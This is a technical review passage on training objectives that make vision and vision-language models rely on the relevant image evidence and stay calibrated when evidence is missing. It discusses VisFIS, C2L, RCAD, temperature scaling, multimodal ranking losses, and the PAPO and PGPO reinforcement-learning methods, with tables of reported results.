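VisFIS assumes that the objects a person marked are present in the model's input. Reich and Schultz (2024) found in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that the detector had recognized everything relevant in only 30% of their GQA training questions. Matching by position also marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 had the right content. If the detector misses a cow, the sufficiency objective trains the model to answer "cow" from whatever else the detector found in that part of the picture.

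They corrected the training data by adding missing objects and fixing misrecognized ones, but the test data still came from the detector. The table shows out-of-distribution accuracy with and without VisFIS.

| Model and data | Training data | Without VisFIS | With VisFIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, GQA | As detected | 43.18 | 44.06 |
| UpDn, GQA | Corrected | 45.40 | 48.67 |
| LXMERT, GQA | As detected | 51.79 | 47.43 |
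| LXMERT, GQA | Corrected | 52.69 | 53.27 |
| UpDn, VQA-HAT | As detected | 24.38 | 24.13 |
| UpDn, VQA-HAT | Corrected | 25.65 | 24.87 |

With ordinary detections, VisFIS barely helped UpDn on GQA and made LXMERT considerably worse. The training set had 580,000 questions, so the small gain for UpDn fits the earlier finding that the method helps less with more data. Correcting the objects made VisFIS useful again on GQA. But the correction requires complete annotations, which few datasets have, and it didn't help on VQA-HAT. VQA-HAT's questions are less explicit about which objects matter, and the available annotations cover only 80 object types.

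Reich and Schultz found in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) that correct answers on these tests can be badly grounded. On a larger version of the GQA test from VisFIS, UpDn was 44.60% accurate, with 14.94 points coming from well-grounded answers and 29.66 from badly grounded ones. A method could therefore score higher on this test without making the model rely more on the relevant objects, and a method that did improve grounding might gain little accuracy.

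Reich and Schultz built a harder test by changing the object that determines the answer. If a question asks which animal is in the picture and the answer is "cat", they change the object's description to "dog" or "bird" and leave the question unchanged. UpDn was 16.27% accurate on the new versions and LXMERT 13.79%, and badly grounded answers made up only 3.7 and 4.8 points of those scores. Training on corrected objects, without any of the extra objectives, raised accuracy to 64.36% and 58.66%. None of the five models they tested was trained with VisFIS, so we don't know whether it would help on this test.

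### Region labels for newer models

Recent work with large vision-language models has mostly used alignment objectives. Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, replaced human annotations with regions that affect a model's answer. Their method cuts an image into objects, fills in one object at a time with an inpainting model, and measures how much confidence two large models lose in the correct answer. It keeps as labels only the regions that affect both models' confidence.

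The experiments trained Qwen3-VL 8B to match its attention to labels from four sources. On held-out questions from NaturalBench, a test built to be hard for vision-language models, ordinary fine-tuning gave 82.33% accuracy. Labels from two models that draw boxes on request lowered this to 80.84% and 81.02%, a third model's labels raised it to 83.02%, and the new labels raised it to 85.80%. The new labels also improved scores on three other benchmarks by 0.3 to 2.5 points.

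The quality of the labels therefore seems to matter. In a sample of 50 questions, the new labels also overlapped most with regions marked by people. But the comparison has no control with random regions of the same size, so part of the gain could come from regularization, as it did with HINT and SCR. Faults in the models used to choose the labels also cause errors in the labels. For counting questions, the method sometimes marks the background, because the inpainting model can add objects there and change the count.

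Human boxes can be incomplete too. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) tested models on questions about medical scans and found that cropping a scan to the correct region lowered accuracy for every model. The models may have needed the surrounding anatomy, or they may have handled cropped scans badly. If the surroundings do carry evidence, an uncertainty objective based on those boxes would train a model to ignore it. In the same experiments, fine-tuning on answers alone made a model worse at locating the evidence, while a modest amount of training on locations preserved its ability both to answer questions and to locate the evidence.

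### Both kinds of masking in one loss for text

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *C2L*, combined both kinds of masking in a single loss for text classifiers. For each text *x*, they make one copy $x^-$ with a key word masked and another copy $x^+$ with an irrelevant word masked. In a review that calls a film boring, $x^-$ hides "boring" and $x^+$ hides a word such as "movie". The loss is

$$L_c = \max\bigl(0,\ 1 + s(x,x^+) - s(x,x^-)\bigr)$$

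where *s* is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts. If the distances are 0.4 to $x^+$ and 0.9 to $x^-$, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero when $x^-$ is at least 1 further from the original than $x^+$ is.

Both copies contain a mask token, so detecting the token doesn't help the model tell them apart. VisFIS gets a similar benefit from combining the sufficiency and uncertainty objectives. But C2L sets no target for the prediction on $x^-$, so the model could represent that text very differently from the original and still classify it with high confidence. The loss encourages sensitivity to key words without requiring uncertainty when they are missing.

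Choi and colleagues rank candidate key words by their gradients and then test them. The language model BERT proposes four substitutes for each candidate, and the classifier labels the four resulting texts. If the labels are evenly divided among the classes, the word counts as key. Using several substitutes makes the decision less dependent on any single mistake by the classifier, but would not remove a bias that affects all four labels.

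The main test used film reviews that people had edited just enough to reverse the sentiment. After training on 1,700 original reviews, an ordinary BERT classifier was 89.3% accurate on the edited ones, and C2L was 92.6% accurate. Choosing the word with the largest gradient, without the substitution test, gave 91.9%, and choosing by attention gave 90.5%. On edited examples of whether one sentence follows from another, C2L raised accuracy from 52.7% to 54.5%, but a method that masks random words and refills them with a language model reached 53.8%. These are averages of three runs with standard deviations of up to about 3 points, so the advantage of choosing words carefully is uncertain.

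## What the objectives do to calibration

Papers on lowering a classifier's confidence when evidence is missing often merge three questions when they discuss calibration: whether confidence matches accuracy on complete inputs, whether it does so on partly masked inputs, and whether low confidence indicates an unfamiliar input. The answers can differ for the same classifier.

Suppose five classifiers each choose among ten kinds of animal. All are right on 90% of complete photographs. When the animal is masked, they are still right on 40%, because the background gives some clues. Each classifier has one confidence level for all complete photographs and one for all masked ones.

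| Confidence, complete | Confidence, masked | Calibration error, complete | Calibration error, masked | Does low confidence flag masked photographs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.58 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No |

The second classifier almost reaches the uniform target and is underconfident by 30 percentage points on masked photographs. The third is badly overconfident but still flags every masked photograph, because detection depends only on the order of the confidence values. The fifth would look perfectly calibrated in a test that pooled equal numbers of masked and unmasked photographs, because 65% of its answers would be right overall, which matches its confidence.

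The 30-point error arises only if the classifier's probabilities still differ by tiny amounts that rank the classes by the background. If the probabilities are exactly equal, its choice is arbitrary and right 10% of the time. When the classes are equally common, this second classifier is calibrated on masked photographs as a whole, although it discards useful information.

### What a background is worth on ImageNet-9

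In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how well networks classify photographs from the background alone. They covered the object in each ImageNet-9 test photograph with tiles of background. Guessing among the nine classes gives 11.1% accuracy. Five networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet-9 scored between 41.5% and 45.7%, while five trained on all of ImageNet scored between 11.9% and 20.7%. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more training images explained the difference and found no evidence for either.

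A ResNet-50 scored 43.6% after the first kind of training and 17.8% after the second. If an uncertainty objective flattened its probabilities without changing its ranking of the classes, the model would be underconfident by about 32 points in the first case and 7 in the second. The damage to calibration therefore depends on how much the classifier still relies on the background.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on photographs with randomly swapped backgrounds. It was about 15% accurate on backgrounds alone, so the confidence of a uniform prediction would be only 4 points below its accuracy. If an uncertainty objective also stops the classifier from using the background, accuracy and confidence on masked images fall together. Qin and colleagues' networks seem to have behaved like this, since their accuracy on scrambled images fell close to chance. The classifier then loses accuracy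 on ordinary images. The network trained on swapped backgrounds was less accurate than an ordinary one on the original photographs, because the background helps there.

### Confidence scores without accuracy

Four of the main studies of these objectives, by Feng, Moon, Chang, Ying and their colleagues, report no ECE. Ying and colleagues come closest, with the average confidence of their models when only irrelevant objects remain. An average like this can set a minimum for the ECE:

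$$\mathrm{ECE} \ge \bigl|\text{accuracy} - \text{average confidence}\bigr|$$

The ECE can be larger than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, because overconfidence in one bin and underconfidence in another cancel in the averages but not in the ECE. Calculating the gap also requires the accuracy on the same masked inputs, which Ying and colleagues don't give.

VisFIS lowered average confidence on inputs without the key objects from 55.17% to 43.64%. If the models could still reach 40% accuracy using the question and the irrelevant objects, their average overconfidence would fall from 15 points to 4. If they could reach 50%, they would go from 5 points overconfident to 6 points underconfident. With the uncertainty objective alone, confidence was 4.16%, which would be far too low in either case.

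Feng and colleagues' results show that calibration can differ from human judgement. Their tests with people used only inputs that the model had answered correctly in full. Input reduction preserved the model's answers, so it was also right on every shortened input. Its confidence of 0.91 on the one-word question "did" was therefore not too high statistically, and is a fault only if confidence should reflect evidence that a person would accept.

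MASKER's AUROC gains concern only the third question. Liu and colleagues found a lower ECE with Soft Augmentation, but they designed its graded targets to avoid a uniform prediction while part of the object is still visible.

### Reducing confidence along adversarial directions

Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Unlearning*, developed an uncertainty objective that needs no importance masks. Their method, RCAD, makes its own unfamiliar inputs:

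1. Compute the task loss on a training image and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
2. Move the image a long way in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Train the classifier to give the correct label for the original image and a high-entropy prediction for the moved one.

In symbols:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \alpha\,\nabla_x \log p_y(x), \qquad L = -\log p_y(x) - \lambda\,H\bigl(p(\tilde{x})\bigr)$$

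The step size α was usually 0.5, about ten times as large as in ordinary adversarial training, and the weight λ was 0.02. Training took up to 30% longer. Setlur and colleagues treat the labels of RCAD's altered images as unknown because these images no longer look like the originals.

RCAD uses this direction because it contains noise features that happen to match the training labels. Exaggerating these features and then penalizing confidence makes the classifier rely on them less. Setlur and colleagues prove this for a linear model with one real feature and many noise features, provided the training set and the step are large enough. In a test with 20 training examples, an ordinary linear model never exceeded 70% accuracy on new data, while RCAD with a step of 0.7 reached 100%.

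A step of 0.01 made the linear model depend on noise more than ordinary training did. A step that small leaves much of the real feature in the altered input, so the entropy term trains the model to ignore real evidence.

The next table gives the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 in the experiments on photographs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | RCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 training images | 28.5 | 27.1 | 30.4 |
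| CIFAR-100, 10,000 training images | 60.4 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-100, full training set | 76.4 | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 93.1 | 95.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.4 | 62.4 | 67.3 |

The gains were largest when training images were scarce, as expected if the method removes chance correlations. On ImageNet, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with RCAD gave 77.76% accuracy, compared with 77.45% for ordinary fine-tuning. *Adversarial Unlearning* reports gains of about 25 points on some kinds of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, such as those with Gaussian noise. On a few datasets, label smoothing on the same heavily perturbed images worked about as well as RCAD, so the form of the uncertainty loss may matter less than the choice of images.

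Setlur and colleagues report accuracy for these classifiers but no calibration error. They report negative log-likelihood (NLL) on test data, where lower is better, for five tasks in which the model predicts a number instead of a class by outputting a mean and a variance. RCAD improved NLL on four tasks, for example from 2.85 to 2.60 on Boston house prices, and worsened it from 0.97 to 1.09 on wine quality. These figures don't isolate calibration, because a lower NLL can come from more accurate means as well as from better variances. They also don't show how confident an RCAD classifier is when a key feature is missing, since the method exaggerates features instead of removing them.

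### Margin and consistency supervision

Khazem measures calibration directly for an invariance objective, reporting ECE and NLL for the method that combines a consistency loss under noise and blur with a penalty on small margins. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Focal loss reduces the weight of examples the model already classifies confidently, and Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The last column shows the ECE after temperature scaling, a correction applied after training.

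| Training | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.41 | 2.458 | 24.57 | 3.42 |
| Focal loss | 62.93 | 1.550 | 12.86 | 3.18 |
| Label smoothing | 65.38 | 1.576 | 3.14 | 2.89 |
| Mixup | 66.34 | 1.407 | 7.52 | 2.95 |
| Margin and consistency | 69.23 | 1.310 | 3.13 | 2.68 |

Before temperature scaling, the new method cut the ECE by 21 points, but label smoothing did equally well. The new method had better accuracy and NLL than label smoothing. On CIFAR-10 it had the lowest ECE, 2.48%, compared with 3.26% for Mixup and 9.10% for ordinary training.

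Both parts of the loss helped lower the ECE. With a different network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, the ECE on CIFAR-100 was 19.29% after ordinary training, 16.45% with the margin penalty, 14.32% with the consistency loss and 12.62% with both. An ECE of 12.62% is still high, so the very low ECE of the ResNet-50 may not carry over to other architectures.

A consistency loss can reduce overconfidence because it penalizes extreme predictions that become less extreme when the image is slightly blurred. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.999 on the clean image and 0.9 on the blurred copy. Lowering the clean-image probability to 0.98 raises the task loss by 0.019 but cuts the consistency loss, at Khazem's weight of 0.5, by 0.024. Many methods block the gradient on the clean prediction because it can weaken a correct answer, but here that gradient helps reduce overconfidence. The margin penalty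 also doesn't require high confidence. It stops once the correct class's score exceeds every other score by 1, and with 100 classes the correct class's probability can then be as low as 0.027.

These measurements concern complete images, and nothing in the consistency loss lowers confidence when the object is gone.

### Requiring only that confidence not rise

A weaker demand than the uniform target is that removing evidence should never raise confidence. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, apply this rule to classifiers that combine several modalities, or kinds of input, such as a photograph and a text. If *S* is a set of modalities and *T* is a smaller set contained in it, the loss is

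$$L_{\mathrm{rank}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{conf}(x_T) - \mathrm{conf}(x_S)\bigr)$$

During training, Ma and colleagues remove one modality at a time in random order and compare the input after each removal with the input before it. The classifier also learns to predict the correct label from the incomplete inputs.

Suppose a classifier has calibrated confidence of 0.9 on a complete photograph and 0.4 on its background alone. The ranking loss is zero, so it does not change either value, while a uniform target over ten classes would push the 0.4 toward 0.1. Ma and colleagues also tried minimizing the difference conf($x_T$) − conf($x_S$) without the cut-off at zero. The classifier then had extremely low confidence on each modality on its own, even when one modality was enough for a correct answer.

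The ranking loss avoids this bias by leaving the classifier some freedom, but that freedom also limits what the loss can achieve. A classifier can satisfy it with a confidence of 0.9 on both the photograph and the bare background, so calibration on incomplete inputs has to come from the ordinary classification loss on those inputs.

Ma and colleagues added their loss to three existing methods and measured how often confidence rose when they removed a modality. CPM-Nets classifies from whichever modalities are present, MIWAE fills in the missing ones, and MMTM connects two image networks. MMTM cannot run with a modality missing, so they used strong noise instead of removing one.

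| Method and data | Confidence rises, without the loss | Confidence rises, with the loss | Accuracy, without the loss | Accuracy, with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM-Nets, handwritten digits | 17.6% | 3.2% | 89.0 | 93.6 |
| CPM-Nets, animals | 44.4% | 29.0% | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| MIWAE, malware | 39.2% | 8.4% | 86.3 | 88.7 |
| MIWAE, birds | 23.2% | 20.2% | 92.3 | 94.5 |
| MMTM, indoor scenes (NYUD2) | 58.1% | 47.0% | 66.9 | 68.1 |
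| MMTM, indoor scenes (SUN RGB-D) | 57.1% | 52.6% | 62.1 | 62.8 |

Confidence on complete inputs hardly changed, so the loss worked mainly by lowering confidence on incomplete ones. The loss also raised the accuracy of CPM-Nets from 71.2% to 81.1% when heavy noise covered one of the two modalities in the bird data. Across repeated training runs of MMTM, the violation rate correlated closely with a measure of over-reliance on one modality (0.94 and 0.92 on the two datasets). Many of the accuracy gains for CPM-Nets and MIWAE are small compared with the variation between runs.

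Ma and colleagues do not report ECE. They argue that the violation rate measures a different property, which can be measured without labels. NLL improved clearly in a few cases, such as from 0.825 to 0.499 for MIWAE on animals, but barely changed in most others.

A violation rate of zero would not be ideal, because new evidence can rightly lower confidence. Suppose 80% of the birds photographed over a lake are water birds, and fog hides everything about each bird except its outline. The outline looks like a land bird's for 20% of the water birds and 80% of the land birds. From the lake alone, the right confidence in "water bird" is 0.8. If the outline looks like a land bird's, that confidence should fall to 0.5, and if it looks like a water bird's, it should rise to 0.94. The ranking loss would penalize a perfectly calibrated classifier on the 32% of lake photographs where its confidence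 falls. Ma and colleagues justify their rule by noting that adding a modality cannot reduce the information about the label, but that holds only on average.

Li, Chen and Han (2025), in *SimMLM*, rank the task losses instead:

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\ \ell(x_S,y) - \ell(x_T,y)\bigr)$$

This loss penalizes the classifier only when more evidence makes the correct label less likely. In the fog example, it would penalize the falls in confidence for real water birds, which are half of the total, but not those for land birds, whose correct label has become more likely. Li and colleagues report that their loss also reduced calibration error.

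### Calibration when medical tests are missing

Medical data are well suited to studying the second question because patients rarely have every test. But *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) reviewed several families of methods for missing inputs and found no work that measured whether confidence stayed calibrated when an input was absent.

Nguyen, Chung and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Privileged On-Policy Distillation for Calibrated Alzheimer's Diagnosis With Missing Modalities*. Their models use clinical records, biospecimens (genetic and spinal fluid markers) and MRI measurements to classify a person as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. Their method, GRIP, randomly draws plausible values for the missing tests and uses them to make the diagnosis. During training, one network is given the true diagnosis and scores the drawn values. Another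 is given all the tests the patient had and predicts a probability for each diagnosis, which GRIP uses as an additional target.

A classifier trained on that soft target can learn suitable uncertainty even if the target is confident for each patient. If patients with the same clinical record have different MRI scans and different soft diagnoses, the best single prediction from the record is the average of those diagnoses. Training therefore moves the classifier's prediction toward the true posterior instead of the uniform distribution.

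The table shows accuracy for GRIP and ECE for GRIP and three other methods, all trained on every combination of tests. The last column gives the average over the seven combinations.

| Measure | Biospecimens only | Clinical records only | MRI only | All three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP, accuracy | 44.4 | 51.5 | 57.5 | 61.3 | 55.4 |
| GRIP, ECE | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| MMIN, ECE | 2.2 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
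| UniMIX-AD, ECE | 4.0 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 16.4 | 9.9 |
| MoE-Retriever, ECE | 4.4 | 6.9 | 25.3 | 21.9 | 15.7 |

A uniform prediction would assign each of the three diagnoses a probability of 33.3%. That is 11 points below GRIP's accuracy with biospecimens alone and 24 points below its accuracy with MRI alone. The uniform target would therefore be a poor choice for a doctor who has only part of the evidence.

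All four methods were better calibrated with biospecimens alone than with all the inputs. So missing data don't necessarily cause overconfidence when the training set includes examples with the same gaps and their real labels. Nguyen and colleagues also added their two extra networks to other methods. In a new set of runs, this lowered the average ECE of MoE-Retriever from 12.7% to 3.8%, and that of UniMIX-AD from 7.9% to 5.1%.

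### Could temperature scaling do the same job?

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for overconfident networks, divides every class score by one number *T*:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A developer chooses the *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data. A value above 1 lowers confidence and a value below 1 raises it. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

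For complete inputs that resemble the training data, this removes most of the calibration error. In Khazem's experiment, it cut the ordinary network's ECE from 24.57% to 3.42%, nearly as low as margin and consistency training achieved without it. Combining the two gave 2.68%. Anyone who wants only calibrated confidence on such inputs has little reason to add a training objective, though the objective also raised accuracy by almost 6 points.

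A single temperature can't correct confidence on complete and masked inputs separately. Suppose a two-class model's leading score exceeds the other by 3 on a photograph of a gull over a lake, and still does when the gull is masked. Its confidence is 0.95 on both images, or 0.82 on both with *T* = 2, and no temperature would make the two differ. *Robust Multimodal Learning via Entropy-Gated Contrastive Fusion* (2025) makes the same objection for missing modalities, noting that standard temperature scaling calibrates only the predictor that receives all modalities. With two classes, a single temperature also can't improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs, because it never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence. With more classes the order can change, but temperature scaling isn't designed to improve detection.

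Fitting a separate temperature for each pattern of missing inputs solves much of this problem. When Nguyen and colleagues did this for each combination of tests, every method became nearly calibrated on new patients from the same study. The correction worked less well on other groups of patients. On an Australian group, the ECE after recalibration was 4.2% for GRIP and for XGBoost, but between 8.2% and 14.1% for the eight other neural methods. On a third group, it was 8.7% for GRIP, 7.6% for XGBoost and between 8.6% and 19.8% for the others.

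*Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (2026) applies a similar approach to predicting numbers. It sets the width of each prediction interval using held-out examples with the same modality removed. The intervals become wider, and the method needs new calibration data whenever the reasons for missing inputs change.

Separate temperatures can correct the underconfidence that a uniform target causes, as long as the classifier still ranks the classes, because an exactly uniform prediction stays uniform at every temperature. Suppose one of ten classes has a logit 0.1 above the other nine, which are equal, so its confidence is 0.11. If such predictions are correct 40% of the time, a temperature of 0.056 raises the confidence to 0.40 to match.

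Switching temperatures when a feature is missing requires knowing that it is missing. A medical record lists the tests a patient has had, but a photograph of an empty lake has no comparable list that the system could use to select the temperature for images with masked birds. The uncertainty objective is meant to train the network to lower its own confidence in such cases.

Changing the temperature also cannot stop a classifier from using a shortcut. The Waterbirds classifier that uses only the background is already calibrated on data like its training set, so the best temperature for that data is 1. If each type of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, a very high temperature would restore calibration by lowering the classifier's confidence from 0.95 to about 0.5, but half of its answers would still be wrong.

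## Vision-language models: rewarding answers that depend on the image

A classifier with a fixed list of classes can express "I can't tell" only by giving every class the same probability. A vision-language model writes free text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) notes that such models assign probabilities to hundreds of thousands of possible tokens. A uniform distribution over them would produce random word fragments. The right reply to a missing image is a sentence such as "I can't see an image", and a model that has learned this reply will give it with low entropy. High entropy may reflect only a choice of wording, such as "The cube is red" or "It's red".

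Written reasoning makes the final token probabilities even less informative. In one of Welch and colleagues' examples, a model answered "3 inches" when the right answer was 2. Its confidence in 3 inches rose as its reasoning moved toward that answer, and ended higher than when the model answered without reasoning. By the end of the reasoning, the probabilities mostly measured whether the answer agreed with it. Agreement among ten separately generated answers remained a reliable sign of how certain the model should be.

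Recent methods therefore replace the uniform target with the requirement that masking the image make the model's answer less probable. If covering the cube with a patch lowers the probability of "red" from 0.9 to 0.3, the answer depends on the image, but if the probability stays at 0.9, the model is getting the answer from something other than the image.

### Correct answers without the image

Most of these methods use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model generates answers and a program rewards the correct ones. This reward can't make a model use the image if the model can answer from the question alone. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six benchmarks and found that the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, on average, without the images. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out questions,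 it beat all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the images during reinforcement learning and restored them for testing. A model with 3 billion parameters (3B) still improved about half as much as it did when trained with images, and a 7B model improved nearly four fifths as much. As a remedy, they changed the tasks instead of the loss, building scenes in which the question never names the target, so the model has to find it in the image. Training on these scenes raised a 7B model's accuracy at finding the target from 42.5% to 87.5%. Adding a caption that answered the question cut the gain by nearly two thirds, although the images and the reward stayed the same.

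### PAPO, step by step

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, changed the training objective. They first examined 200 errors by a model trained in the usual way and found that 67% came from misreading the image, such as attaching the label *x* to the wrong side of a triangle. Their method, PAPO, adds a measure of image dependence to GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

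1. Generate five responses to a question with its full image. Each earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
2. Subtract the group's average reward and divide by its standard deviation. If two of the five responses are correct, they score 1.22 and the others −0.82. GRPO makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable and those of low-scoring responses less probable.
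3. Divide the image into squares of 14 × 14 pixels and black out each one with probability 0.6.
4. Keep the same five responses and calculate how probable their tokens are given the masked image.
5. Adjust the model to increase the KL divergence between its predictions with the full image and with the masked one.

If *x* is the question with its full image and $x_m$ the question with the masked image, training maximizes

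$$J = J_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x),p(x_m)\bigr) - \eta_1 H\bigl(p(x)\bigr) - \eta_2 H\bigl(p(x_m)\bigr)$$

The weight γ was 0.01 or 0.02. The two entropy terms, which some versions omit, keep training stable. The KL term applies to both correct and wrong responses, so only the task reward favours correct answers.

The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks, most of them in mathematics and logic. DAPO is a later variant of GRPO. The gains are relative and averaged over the benchmarks. The last column covers only the benchmarks that depend most on the image.

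| Model and algorithm | Accuracy without PAPO | Accuracy with PAPO | Relative gain | Gain on image-dependent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, GRPO | 47.92 | 49.92 | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, GRPO | 58.78 | 61.66 | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, DAPO | 52.40 | 55.24 | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, DAPO | 55.01 | 63.16 | 17.5% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, GRPO | 46.84 | 49.30 | 5.3% | 6.3% |

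The 17.5% gain is measured against a DAPO run that collapsed late in training. When Wang and colleagues stabilized that run with an entropy penalty, it reached 62.27%, 0.9 points below PAPO. With GRPO, more than half of the 7B model's gain came from one counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 73.94% to 89.81%.

GRPO normally penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point. Removing this penalty raised the 7B model's average to 61.30%, and adding PAPO raised it to 61.47%. With the penalty also removed, the 3B model averaged 50.18% without PAPO and 53.15% with it, so the evidence for PAPO is stronger at the smaller size.

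PAPO also reduced errors in reading the image by 30.5%. Wang and colleagues examined 60 questions that the GRPO model had failed because it misread the image. The PAPO model answered 41% of them correctly and failed another 25% for a different reason, such as faulty logic. The extra term didn't seem to make models depend on irrelevant images. On text-only questions accompanied by an image of random noise, the 7B model scored 50.55% with PAPO and 50.76% with GRPO.

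### Random masks did better than object masks

Wang and colleagues also tried masking the most important squares, judged by attention scores from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, but random masks gave better results. They argue that the targeted masks hide whole objects, which leads the model to attend to all objects alike instead of the most informative parts. To check this, they examined questions that only the model trained with random masks answered correctly, and found that the other model had mostly misread the image. However, the two models spread their attention over the image in almost the same way, which gives the explanation little support.

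As with the random-supervision controls in visual question answering, PAPO's gain doesn't show that the method found the right evidence. Its masks are random and need no annotation, and the model may benefit just from depending more on images in general.

Blacking out the whole image worked less well than masking part of it. The 3B model averaged 49.26% with 60% of the squares masked and 48.51% with all of them masked, compared with 47.92% for GRPO. If the masked image is always completely black, a model can increase the KL divergence by responding to whether a picture is present, regardless of what it shows.

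### A reward without a ceiling

The classical uncertainty objective minimizes a KL divergence, which reaches its minimum when the model's prediction is uniform. PAPO instead maximizes a KL divergence, which has no upper limit. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives "red" a probability of 0.9 with the full image. If masking lowers this probability to 0.3, the KL divergence is 0.79. At 0.001 it is 5.89, and at one in a million it is 12.11. The model can therefore keep increasing the divergence long after its answer has become fully dependent on the image.

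PAPO's estimate of the divergence may add to the problem. The standard estimate for a sampled token is *r* − log *r* − 1, where *r* is the token's probability with the masked image divided by its probability with the full one. PAPO's published formula inverts this ratio. For a token that is ten times as probable with the full image, the standard estimate is 1.40 and PAPO's is 6.70. If the code follows the formula, a few tokens with extreme ratios can dominate the term.

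Some models did learn to exploit it. With γ at 0.04, the 3B model's average accuracy fell to 34.38%. Without the entropy terms, the 7B model collapsed with γ at 0.02. It began to insert unrelated words and numbers into its reasoning, and the divergence varied 8.4 times as much from token to token as in a model trained with GRPO.

Entropy rose on both full and masked images as the models collapsed, so Wang and colleagues penalized both. They compared several remedies on the 7B model with γ at 0.02:

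| Remedy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, for comparison | 58.78 |
| Stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model | 60.42 |
| Low entropy on full images | 61.12 |
| Low entropy on full and masked images | 61.66 |

Penalizing entropy only on masked images delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

The classical uncertainty objective raises entropy when evidence is missing, while PAPO lowers it. PAPO's KL term rewards only a change in the prediction, so a model that answers "red" with the full image and confidently answers "blue" with the masked one does very well. The entropy penalty also limits the KL term directly. Wang and colleagues estimate entropy from the probabilities of the response the model has already generated, so keeping entropy low on the masked image should stop that response from becoming extremely improbable.

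### Why PGPO uses KL divergence instead of entropy

One could also measure image dependence by how much the image reduces the model's entropy. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, argue against this measure. Suppose a model has to name the colour of a banana, and the only candidates are yellow and green:

| Without the image (yellow, green) | With the image (yellow, green) | Entropy reduction | KL divergence |
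|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0 | 2.65 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.40 | −0.47 | 0.56 |

In the second row, the image reverses a confident guess, but the entropy is the same before and after, so the entropy reduction is zero despite the change. In the third row, an unclear image makes the model less certain, so the entropy reduction is negative. KL divergence is never negative, and it is large whenever the image changes the prediction a lot.

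Ye and colleagues also prove that the average KL divergence equals the information the image gives about the next token. This holds only if the text-only prediction is the average of the model's predictions over all possible images. They compute the text-only prediction by blocking attention to the image, which isn't guaranteed to produce that average. KL divergence also doesn't show whether the image made the prediction more or less accurate.

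Their method, PGPO, uses the divergence to divide credit among the tokens of a response. GRPO gives every token the same score, including words like "therefore" that hardly depend on the image. PGPO compresses the divergences with a logarithm and rescales them to a range of 0 to 1 within each response. A token at 0.1 on this scale gets a weight of 0.25, one at 0.4 gets a weight of 1, and one at 1.0 gets a weight of 3. PGPO then rescales the weights to average 1, which keeps the total credit fixed. Unlike with PAPO, a model therefore can't increase its total credit by inflating the divergence.

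The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, counting an image-centred subset of one benchmark separately. VPPO is an earlier method that trains only on the tokens that depend most on the image.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.30 | 35.97 |
| GRPO | 43.77 | 50.90 |
| DAPO | 43.84 | 52.69 |
| PAPO | 45.19 | 53.58 |
| VPPO | 45.31 | 54.08 |
| PGPO | 46.00 | 54.70 |

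The paper's headline gain of 18.7% is in percentage points over the untrained models. PGPO builds on DAPO and outperforms it by 2.2 and 2.0 points. PGPO took 10.6% more training time, but giving DAPO the same extra time raised the 3B model's average by only 0.09 points.

Reducing the weight of image-independent tokens helped more than increasing the weight of the others. On a geometry benchmark, the 3B model scored 58.76% with DAPO, 59.04% with increases only, 60.34% with reductions only and 62.06% with both. Raising the threshold for a full weight from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the score to 56.11%. The published ablations don't include random weights, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from finding the right tokens and how much from weighting tokens unevenly.

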